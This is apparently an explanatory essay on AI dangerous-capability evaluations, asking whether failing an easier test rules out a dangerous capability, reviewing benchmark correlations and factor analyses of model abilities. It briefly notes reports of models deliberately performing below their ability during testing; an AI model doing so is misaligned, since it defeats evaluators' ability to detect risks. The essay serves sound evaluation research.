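# Correlations between AI capabilities, and whether lacking a weaker one shows that a stronger one is absent

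## What it means to infer one capability from another

Developers of large language models, and some government institutes, test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to attack a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. The results matter because companies' safety frameworks typically commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of ability. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators would like to infer some results from others. In particular, they would like to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it lacks an easier one.

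*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways of testing for misuse: automated assessments, red-teaming (experts act as attackers to see what they can get from the model), and uplift trials, which compare what people manage with and without the model. Automated assessments are the cheapest, but they can still be expensive. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs AI agents through public tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models, and putting one leading model through a single test of general assistance once can cost $2,829. Uplift trials are at the expensive end. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five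 laboratory tasks that model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Such a trial requires a laboratory, independent judges and many volunteers, and the results, published in February 2026, concern models from mid-2025.

Some tests are also dangerous to run. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding out whether a model can do certain tasks in weapons development might require prompting it to do them. Time is also limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators who get three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, and that the developer may still change the model significantly in the last 20 business days before release. Each new version then has to be assessed again.

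If no model that fails a cheap test has been found to have a dangerous capability, an evaluator could skip the expensive test for that capability when a new model fails the cheap one. Whether this is sound depends on what "capability" and "fail" mean, and on how the ability measured by the cheap test is related to the dangerous one.

### Capabilities and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A score is one model's result on a benchmark under one set of conditions. A capability is something a model can do when someone seriously tries to get it to. Researchers often confuse these. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that is assumed to be good at mathematical reasoning because it does well on a mathematics benchmark, although leaked test questions or errors in the answer key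 can distort the result.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define capability in a way that distinguishes it from a score. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More precisely, the evaluator fixes a range of queries and a standard of success for each. The background conditions are how the query is phrased, how the model's answers are sampled, and what software is put around the model. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the queries whenever doing X is the best explanation of that output.

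Harding and Sharadin use a behavioural test for whether a model "tried" to do a task. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it outputs 57. If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told beforehand to output 57 whatever the question also gets the sum right, but it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24. The evaluator discards such answers and judges the model on the rest.

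On this account, a refusal is not evidence of inability, because the model has not attempted the task. Harding and Sharadin think that training on human ratings, which developers use to make models decline harmful requests, mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, not how often its attempts succeed. If the training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, most people would want to say that the ability was gone, but the definition may imply that it is still there. Harding and Sharadin offer an amendment that makes the ability depend on what the model is at all likely to do. The original definition is more cautious for judging danger, which seems right for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

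The definition also makes absence much harder to establish than presence. An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions in which it succeeds, but showing that the model lacks it would require ruling out every set of conditions. In practice, evaluators try several and stop. This search is called elicitation, and it uses prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. The less thorough the elicitation, the weaker a negative result is as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

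How capable a model appears depends partly on how it is tested. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the usual cap on how much computing an agent may use changes how capable it appears and how difficult the tasks are that it can solve. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) finds that models with nearly equal accuracy on one phrasing of each question can differ in how reliably they answer when the phrasing varies. Sometimes the format of the test is the only obstacle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the false-belief test, which checks for an understanding that other people can be mistaken. A model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required form, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show this understanding.

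Harding and Sharadin note that most capabilities have no benchmark of their own, so people already infer them from performance on other tests, commonly MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. For some capabilities, such as making new pathogens, building a direct test would itself be hazardous. Evaluators then use a proxy task that they can run safely, which is useful only if performance on it is related to the dangerous capability.

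### Three kinds of link

Call the weaker capability A and the stronger one B. There are at least three reasons why every model with B might also have A.

One basis for inferring capability A from capability B is logical entailment, which means that doing B includes doing A. For example, a model that finishes a 32-step network attack has finished step 16 of that attack. This follows from how the task is defined, so no experiment could show otherwise.

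Another is a practical prerequisite, where every known way of doing B uses A. For example, the definition of a break-in does not mention commands, but it is hard to see how an AI agent could break into a company's network and copy its files without human help if it could not write commands that a computer will execute correctly. A claim of this kind is wrong if it overlooks a way of doing B. Someone might conclude that a break-in also requires finding flaws in software, overlooking that an agent may be able to get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

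*Declare and Justify* (2024), which argues that regulators should make evaluators state their assumptions, requires that success at any proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is even one unanticipated way to do the dangerous task without succeeding at the proxy, failure at the proxy doesn't show that the dangerous capability is absent. The paper argues that evaluators might be able to meet this condition for misuse by people, if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. It finds no clear way to meet it for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system may exploit routes that no human would take and that need no skill at the proxy. This distinction seems fair, though even for misuse, evaluators would need a good deal of expertise.

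The remaining kind is an empirical regularity, in which models with B have so far also had A, whether or not anyone can explain why. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a call for research on capability evaluations that closed in April 2025, includes results that illustrate this. The best models scored less than 2% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's o3 model later scored 25%, according to OpenAI. It also scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, where the previous best was 56%. Proving a theorem doesn't require knowing chemistry, but the same model improved on both benchmarks. One model isn't enough to establish a regularity, and even a regularity seen across many models depends on how developers train them, which can change.

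Entailment needs no evidence, so all the disputes are about prerequisites and regularities. These two look alike in the data, because in both cases no model in a table of results has B without A. Telling them apart requires an argument about how anyone could do B, and that argument is what would justify trusting the link for a new model of an unfamiliar kind.

### Which way the inference runs

If capability B requires capability A, then a model without A also lacks B, but a model with A may or may not have B. For example, sight-reading a sonata requires the ability to read music, but many people who can read music cannot sight-read a sonata.

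Suppose that 12 of 20 models have capability A, 3 of those 12 also have capability B, and no model has B without A.

| | Has B | Lacks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Lacks A | 0 | 8 | 8 |

None of the eight models that lack A has B, so learning that a model lacks A shows that it lacks B too. Learning that a model has A raises the chance that it has B from 3 in 20 (15%) to 3 in 12 (25%), which is some evidence of B but far from enough to show it. A correlation coefficient cannot express this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever capability one starts from.

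In practice, an easier test can show that a danger is absent but never that it is present. Open Philanthropy says that Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles, measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability and does not directly test for abilities such as discovering elite "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. A model that solves the puzzles may or may not be able to find such vulnerabilities. Once all new models solve the puzzles, the benchmark can no longer rule out the danger for any new model.

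Evaluators see scores rather than capabilities, so the inference has two steps. They first conclude from a failed test for A that the model lacks A, which requires adequate elicitation. They then conclude that it lacks B, which requires the link between A and B to hold. Wrongly failing a model on the test for A is worse than wrongly passing it. If a model passes because it memorised the answers, the evaluator goes on to run an expensive test for B that may have been unnecessary. If it fails because nobody found the right prompt, the evaluator may miss a dangerous capability. Leaked test questions are therefore a smaller problem here than poor elicitation, though they are a serious problem for ranking models.

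"Lacks A" also needs a strict definition. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful abilities, a single success in any situation may be cause for concern. If every success at B uses A, it follows only that a model's success rate at B cannot exceed its success rate at A. A model that manages A one time in ten would fail most tests of A with a pass mark of 50%, but it might still manage B one time in ten. An attacker with 20 independent tries would then have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

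Another gap, which matters most for misuse, is between what a model can do and what a person can do by using it. Harding and Sharadin draw this distinction but leave the relation between the two for other work. If a model lacks A, which B requires, it cannot do B alone, but a user who already has A may be able to do B with the model's help. The model's lack of A therefore gives no protection against that user.

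### What evaluators want from such links

Open Philanthropy lists three ways that knowing how capabilities relate could help evaluators. They could use the results of cheaper evaluations to decide when to run a costly one. They could spot surprising results that call for more thorough testing. "Most ambitiously", they could predict important capability levels from simpler tests.

These three uses make different demands. To decide when to run a resource-intensive test, evaluators need an easier test that every model with the dangerous capability would pass, and it does little harm if many harmless models pass it too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that evaluations vary in both the resources they take and the strength of the evidence they give, so evaluators have to trade one against the other. Spotting surprises requires only that the capabilities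 usually occur together. If models that program well have nearly always been good at security puzzles, one that writes excellent code but fails the puzzles deserves a second look. The elicitation may have been poor, or the model may have been performing below its ability, which Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed in experiments. The pattern can have exceptions, because those are what the evaluator is looking for. Prediction demands the most, because it needs a relationship that is exact enough to estimate how much of B goes with a given amount of A and that also holds for models that do not exist yet.

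Open Philanthropy offered to fund research into whether such relationships exist. It asked how robustly simple measures predict complex capabilities, including ones that emerge only in larger models, and how the relationship changes with a model's size, its architecture and the kind of capability. It also asked whether anyone can predict how smoothly performance on a given task will improve. This matters for using a test of a weaker capability to rule out a stronger one, because a capability that appears suddenly between one model and the next leaves little room for a warning. Finally, it asked whether a dangerous capability breaks down into meaningful components that evaluators can track separately, which would give them prerequisites to test one at a time.

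For new tests, the same document favors evaluating specific dangerous capabilities over evaluating general precursors as substitutes. By this standard, a test of attacking computer systems is better than a test of programming, and a test of the hardest steps in such an attack is better still.

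## How strongly capabilities go together across models

An easier or more general test can stand in for a specific one only if the same models tend to do well on both. To check this, researchers build a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then compare the columns two at a time. The correlation between two tests is high if the models rank in much the same order on both.

### Rank correlations

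Here are invented scores, in per cent, for five models on three tests.

| Model | School maths | Research maths | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 96 | 20 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 60 | 65 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line when one test is plotted against another. For the two maths tests it is only 0.60, even though the five models rank in the same order on both. This is because models 3, 4 and 5 all score close to the maximum on school maths, while their scores on research maths range from 5 to 60.

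Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by replacing each score with the model's rank on that test. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests, and there are n models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). For the two maths tests, every d is 0, so the correlation is 1. On the security puzzles, models 2 and 3 trade places, as do models 4 and 5, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation with either maths test is 0.80.

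This suits language models because they typically get close to the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. But ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The two points between models 4 and 5 on school maths may be luck, yet they count for as much as the 40 points between models 1 and 2. Even with a perfect rank correlation, an evaluator can't tell how much of one ability to expect from a given amount of another.

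Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its public collection, keeping a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph of the write-up gives these last two figures the other way round, and the number of benchmarks appears as both 17 and 15. The newsletter summary from Epoch AI has 15 benchmarks and the higher figure within categories, which is also what one would expect.)

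These rank correlations can be converted into the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one that does better on one test also does better on another. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, that chance is about 80% for a correlation of 0.79 and about 75% for 0.68, compared with 50% for guessing. So a coding benchmark predicts the order of models on a maths benchmark nearly as well as another maths benchmark would, but the prediction is still wrong for about one pair in four.

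Epoch cautions that some of the individual correlations come from very few models, and that those models are not a random sample. With only five shared models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is steadier, although the pairs are not independent because they share models and benchmarks.

The other problem is the range of release dates. The time-horizon results from the evaluation organisation METR, which estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test would rank those two models the same way, which pushes the correlations up. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and within such a narrow window two tests are more likely to rank models differently. An evaluator assessing a new model usually compares it with models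 of about the same date, so correlations across six years of releases probably overstate how much an easier test would help.

Epoch treats the general agreement between benchmarks as support for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks. The benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, but this is not independent evidence for it, because the index uses those benchmarks as inputs. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so a benchmark can contribute to the index and still order the models quite differently.

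### What factor analysis does with the whole table

Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, which is too many to take in one at a time. Two families of methods summarise them.

Principal component analysis puts all the tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variation measures how much of the table of scores one number per model can reproduce. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

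The simplest version of factor analysis assumes that each score is y = λg + ε, where g is the AI model's general ability, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the test depends on g, and ε is whatever is peculiar to that test. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets it out as one of several rival models of benchmark scores. If this version is right, g accounts for all the correlation between tests. Other versions have several factors, which may themselves correlate.

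Suppose there are two maths tests and two coding tests. The maths tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, as do the coding tests, and every maths test correlates at 0.6 with every coding test. Three standard methods give these descriptions of the same correlations:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Principal components | One general component with 75% of the variation; a "maths minus coding" component with 15% |
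| Correlated factors | A maths factor with 40% and a coding factor with 40%, which correlate at 0.75 |
| General factor plus group factors | A general factor with 60%, a maths factor with 10% and a coding factor with 10% |

All three are correct, but readers will conclude that there is one ability if they read only the top row, or two if they read only the middle row.

Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. Under one common rule, they keep a component only if it explains more variance than a single test contributes on average. The "maths minus coding" component in this example doesn't, so they would keep only one component, even though the example was built with two groups of tests. Under another rule, parallel analysis, they keep the components that explain more variance than the corresponding components in random data of the same size.

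### How many factors researchers have found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. A rule that balances fit against simplicity pointed to three factors, which correspond roughly to comprehension (33% of the variation), reasoning (31%) and predicting the next word of a text (17%). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes this as the first time such methods were applied to language models.

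The three factors correlate moderately, and the weakest correlation (0.22) is between reasoning and next-word prediction. Models trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) but lower next-word prediction scores (−0.50), a pattern that one general factor could not represent. The sample is small, though, with barely more models than tasks, and Burnell and colleagues call the fit of their three-factor model "somewhat poor". One standard measure of misfit was 0.26, well above a common cut-off of 0.08 for acceptable fit. When they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, the tasks fell into much the same groups.

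*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) uses a much larger sample. The sample began as 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were slight variants of one another, and counting them separately would make the sample look bigger than it is. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models by clustering, then dropped models that had the same number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and very similar names, which left 591. Similar names are a crude guide to whether two models are distinct, but two looser filters, which kept 1,599 and 2,415 models, led to similar results.

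All the correlations between Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. For comparison, correlations between tests of human abilities average about 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. But that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with only a general factor also fitted badly. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a weaker factor shared by the reading and knowledge tests. They also had to let three pairs of closely related tests correlate beyond what these factors explained.

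Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests are parts of MMLU, the exam of academic knowledge. The lowest correlation in their table, 0.35, is between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions, both from MMLU. These probably measure the same ability, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that two tests measure different ones.

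In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined whether the general factor has changed over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, so the main analyses use fewer models and benchmarks. In one of them, Krakauer divided the models by release date and ran a separate principal component analysis for each period, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

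| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the results as showing that models improved uniformly while developers were mainly making them larger, and that abilities began to separate when models trained for long chains of reasoning arrived. That may be right, but the samples are very small. Three models can differ along at most two independent directions, so the first component must account for at least half of the variation whatever their scores. The fall to 64% is based on four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation could also contribute to the fall, because scores on a saturated test hardly vary and the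 remaining variation may be mostly noise.

Pooling the models gives a first component with about 93% of the variation, more than in any single period, because pooling adds the large differences between old and new models to the smaller ones between contemporaries. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 93% to 81% on the four benchmarks. With the science test GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, it fell from 90% to 77%. A model that is good for its date on one test therefore tends to be good for its date on the others, so the general factor does not come only from newer models being better at everything.

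Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but much of the pattern follows from the arithmetic. The five tests contribute almost equally to the component, so each model's remaining scores have to add up to about zero, and the correlations between them have to average about −0.25 whatever the data. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests some division between difficult reasoning and more routine execution.

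Other recent analyses mostly find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% across 83 models, but its six domains are all kinds of creativity, and similar tests naturally produce a large common factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, but parallel analysis allows up to three factors, and the main experiments use three.

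The disagreement about the number of factors is smaller than it looks. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component accounts for at least (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variation. For the 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' study, with an average correlation of 0.56, this is at least 58%. Their three factors are therefore compatible with a large general component. Their method divides that component into correlated parts, as the correlated-factor method did with maths and coding in the invented example. The same calculation for Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests gives at least 75%. Ilić and Gignac report a lower figure, 65.6%, because they assign some of the shared variation to the reading-and-knowledge factor and to the three extra correlations.

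Some of the disagreement between the studies is real. Burnell and colleagues included direct measures of next-word prediction, which instruction training affects differently from other abilities, and the exam-style tests in Ilić and Gignac's study would not have detected this. Krakauer's result changes when one science test is added. A factor can only appear if the tests and the models vary in the relevant respect, so finding one factor across academic benchmarks does not show that skill at attacking networks would follow the same factor.

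### General ability and dangerous capabilities

The number of factors matters less for ruling out a danger than how closely scores on the test for that danger follow general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this for a range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. Their main concern was that developers might present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They used each model's position on that component as its capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after rescoring the benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

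Three of the benchmarks are parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. Ren and colleagues score a model as safer the less of this it knows, so the correlations they report are negative (−0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity). The table below reverses the scoring for WMDP, which changes only the sign of each correlation, and leaves the other benchmarks as Ren and colleagues scored them.

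| Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | More hazardous knowledge | 0.875 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | More hazardous knowledge | 0.860 |
| WMDP, chemistry | More hazardous knowledge | 0.811 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| GPQA | More correct answers in science | 0.777 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.314 |
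| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |

Across these models, scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions behave much like scores on another general knowledge exam. Their correlations with the combined score from 12 general benchmarks are well above 0.675, the average correlation between pairs of those benchmarks. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because a score that combines 12 tests contains less noise than any one test and so tends to correlate better with everything. Even so, a model with low general ability was very likely to know less hazardous biology than one with high general ability.

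Resistance to jailbreaks and to sycophancy does not improve with general capability in this sample, and if anything it gets worse. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ratings and their safety in a test of how readily they take harmful actions. This is what one would expect if general scores track what models can do but are a poor guide to what they are inclined to do. A test that mixes ability and inclination, for example by counting refusals as failures, can therefore make a dangerous ability look unrelated to general ability when it isn't.

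The WMDP result falls well short of showing that general scores can rule out a dangerous capability. Epoch AI points out that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test targets the tacit, practical knowledge that would matter for making a pathogen. The best models are also approaching the maximum WMDP score. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scores around 87%, against an expert baseline of 60%. And the 26 models differed widely, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. If the scatter around the trend is the same everywhere, the correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.5 among models whose general scores are a third as spread out.

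Very few studies have made this kind of comparison with tests of what models can actually do in a dangerous domain. The most direct measurements are Ren and colleagues' three WMDP figures, all of which come from multiple-choice questions. Comparable figures for carrying out a network attack or guiding someone through laboratory work are hard to find. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* says one could argue that coding and cybersecurity skills are highly correlated, which is plausible but is not a measurement. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' scores on different dangerous capabilities with one another, not with a general score. It found correlations of 0.33 to 0.56, none of them significant after correction for multiple tests.

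Data for better comparisons is starting to appear. SecureBio now publishes a "Bio Capabilities Index" that combines results from its biosecurity evaluations. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. It puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It gives no correlation between the cyber index and the general one, so we can't tell from it whether Mythos Preview was further ahead in cybersecurity than its general ability would predict. The analysis also shows that saturated benchmarks can hide a difference between models. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder tests of exploiting software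 flaws.

One developer's models can score consistently above or below their general level in a particular domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have scored above their general index in software engineering across most generations, and below it in maths, although the maths gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The same could happen with a dangerous capability. If one developer's models were consistently better at attacking networks than other models with the same general scores, a cut-off based on those other models would let the developer's models skip the cyber tests too easily, even if the overall correlation was high.

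## Why scores rise together

A correlation between two tests across existing models supports a prediction about a new model only if whatever caused the correlation still operates in that model. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Shoe size is therefore a fair guide to vocabulary in a school with pupils aged five to sixteen, but it is little use in a class of ten-year-olds, where age barely varies.

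Language models' scores could rise together for at least three reasons. Models might use a common ability on all sorts of tests, so that improving it raises every score. The scores might have a shared cause, since larger models, models trained with more computing power and newer models tend to do better on most tests. Or developers might train their models for many skills at once, such as maths and coding, so that these improve together.

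These explanations can overlap. Making a model larger might strengthen one common ability or many separate abilities at once. Evidence that scores rise with model size therefore doesn't settle whether there is a common ability.

### Taking out size

Suppose that size accounts for 60% of the variation in each of several tests, and that scores on these tests are unrelated among models of the same size. Every pair of tests then has a correlation of 0.6. A factor model with one factor reproduces these correlations exactly, with a "general ability" that accounts for 60% of the variation in each test. But this ability is just size. The factor model has no variable for size, so the variation that size causes appears as general ability.

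Ryan Kearns looks for this problem in real scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. The data cover 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for models that anyone can download. They range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The tests are 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

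Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each task's scores against the logarithm of model size. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Kearns then measured how far each model was above or below the curve, and correlated these differences between tasks. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. At these averages, the better of two models on one task is also better on another about 73% of the time, and about 67% of the time after adjusting for size. The largest eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the leading component accounts for, fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

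Size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains. If size accounts for a share s of the variation in each of two tests, and the tests correlate at r, the correlation left after removing size is roughly (r − s) / (1 − s). A fall from 0.64 to 0.48 corresponds to an s of about 0.31, in the middle of the range Kearns found. For the correlation to disappear, s would have to be 0.64, and size doesn't account for that much of the variation on any of the 19 tasks.

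### The structured capabilities model

In an ordinary factor model of the same data, one dominant factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Model size predicts about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns argues that the factor is a proxy for size, and that this also best explains the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found.

The "structured capabilities model" that Kearns proposes instead makes two changes. One is to treat size as an input to each capability:

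capability = w × log(size) + a part that size does not predict

Each test score then depends on these capabilities, as in ordinary factor analysis. The weight w differs between capabilities, so some can grow faster with model size than others.

The other change is to rescale the scores. Kearns replaces a score B with log[(B − c) / (1 − B)], where c is the score from pure guessing, up to constants that differ by task. On a test with four options, a rise from 62.5% to 85% then counts the same as a rise from 85% to about 95.6%. This seems reasonable, because gains are harder to see when a model is close to the maximum.

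The table compares three versions, each with five factors. The measure of misfit is the one on which Burnell and colleagues' model scored 0.26.

| Version | Largest factors' shares of the common variation | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Rescaled scores, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Rescaled scores, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

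The middle row has almost the same factors as the bottom one, so rescaling, rather than including size, broke up the dominant factor. Kearns, however, says that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. Including size made the fit slightly worse by this measure, but it improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). That is a good reason to include size, but not evidence that the general factor was only size. Replacing one large factor with two doesn't rule out a general ability either, because the factors in these models can correlate with each other.

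Calling the factor a proxy for size is also a problem. If larger models do better because size gives them more of some common ability, a factor that measures this ability should correlate with size. Controlling for size would then remove real differences in ability. Kearns states that the statistical model is observational and supports no causal claims.

Kearns also tested whether the capability estimates predict results on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the bottom 80% of scores on the remaining task to learn how they depend on those capabilities, and then predicted the top 20%. On the rescaled scores, the mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a method based on principal components, and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the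 difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap between their average errors comes from a single task. Both methods did much better than size alone, so an evaluator can predict a model's score much better from its results on other tasks than from its size.

### Compute, date and shared ancestry

A model's size is more than its number of parameters. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much text they trained on, and therefore in how much computing power went into them. Later models also benefit from better data and methods at any size. These differences may explain some of the 0.48 that remains in Kearns's data. Date had a measurable effect in Krakauer's data, where the first component shrank when he removed the time trend.

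Many models on public leaderboards are also fine-tuned versions of the same base model (one that has only had its initial training on large amounts of text), so they share many of its strengths and weaknesses. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, adjust for the base model across more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks. They find three linked capabilities, with general problem-solving affecting instruction-following, which affects mathematical reasoning. If that is right, training that improves problem-solving should also improve maths, whatever the base model. However, they infer the causal direction from a statistical model that assumes linear relationships. Training one capability and measuring the effect on the others would provide stronger evidence.

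### One ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* asks whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. If it is contingent, there are many abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Scores still rise together in that case because customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of this work. To a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same in both cases.

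Epoch's principal component analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates based on the most similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are. The first component captures about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model has to do well on many tests to score highly on this component.

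The second component is borderline significant when compared with random data. It gives positive weights to tests of agents that operate a computer or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. The maths gap has since nearly closed for some Claude models, but this doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic may have worked on maths or general improvement may have raised maths scores too.

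The best evidence for a common ability comes from *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). The researchers suspected that benchmarks rank models differently because some models have had more practice at particular kinds of tasks. To remove this advantage, they fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training examples for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

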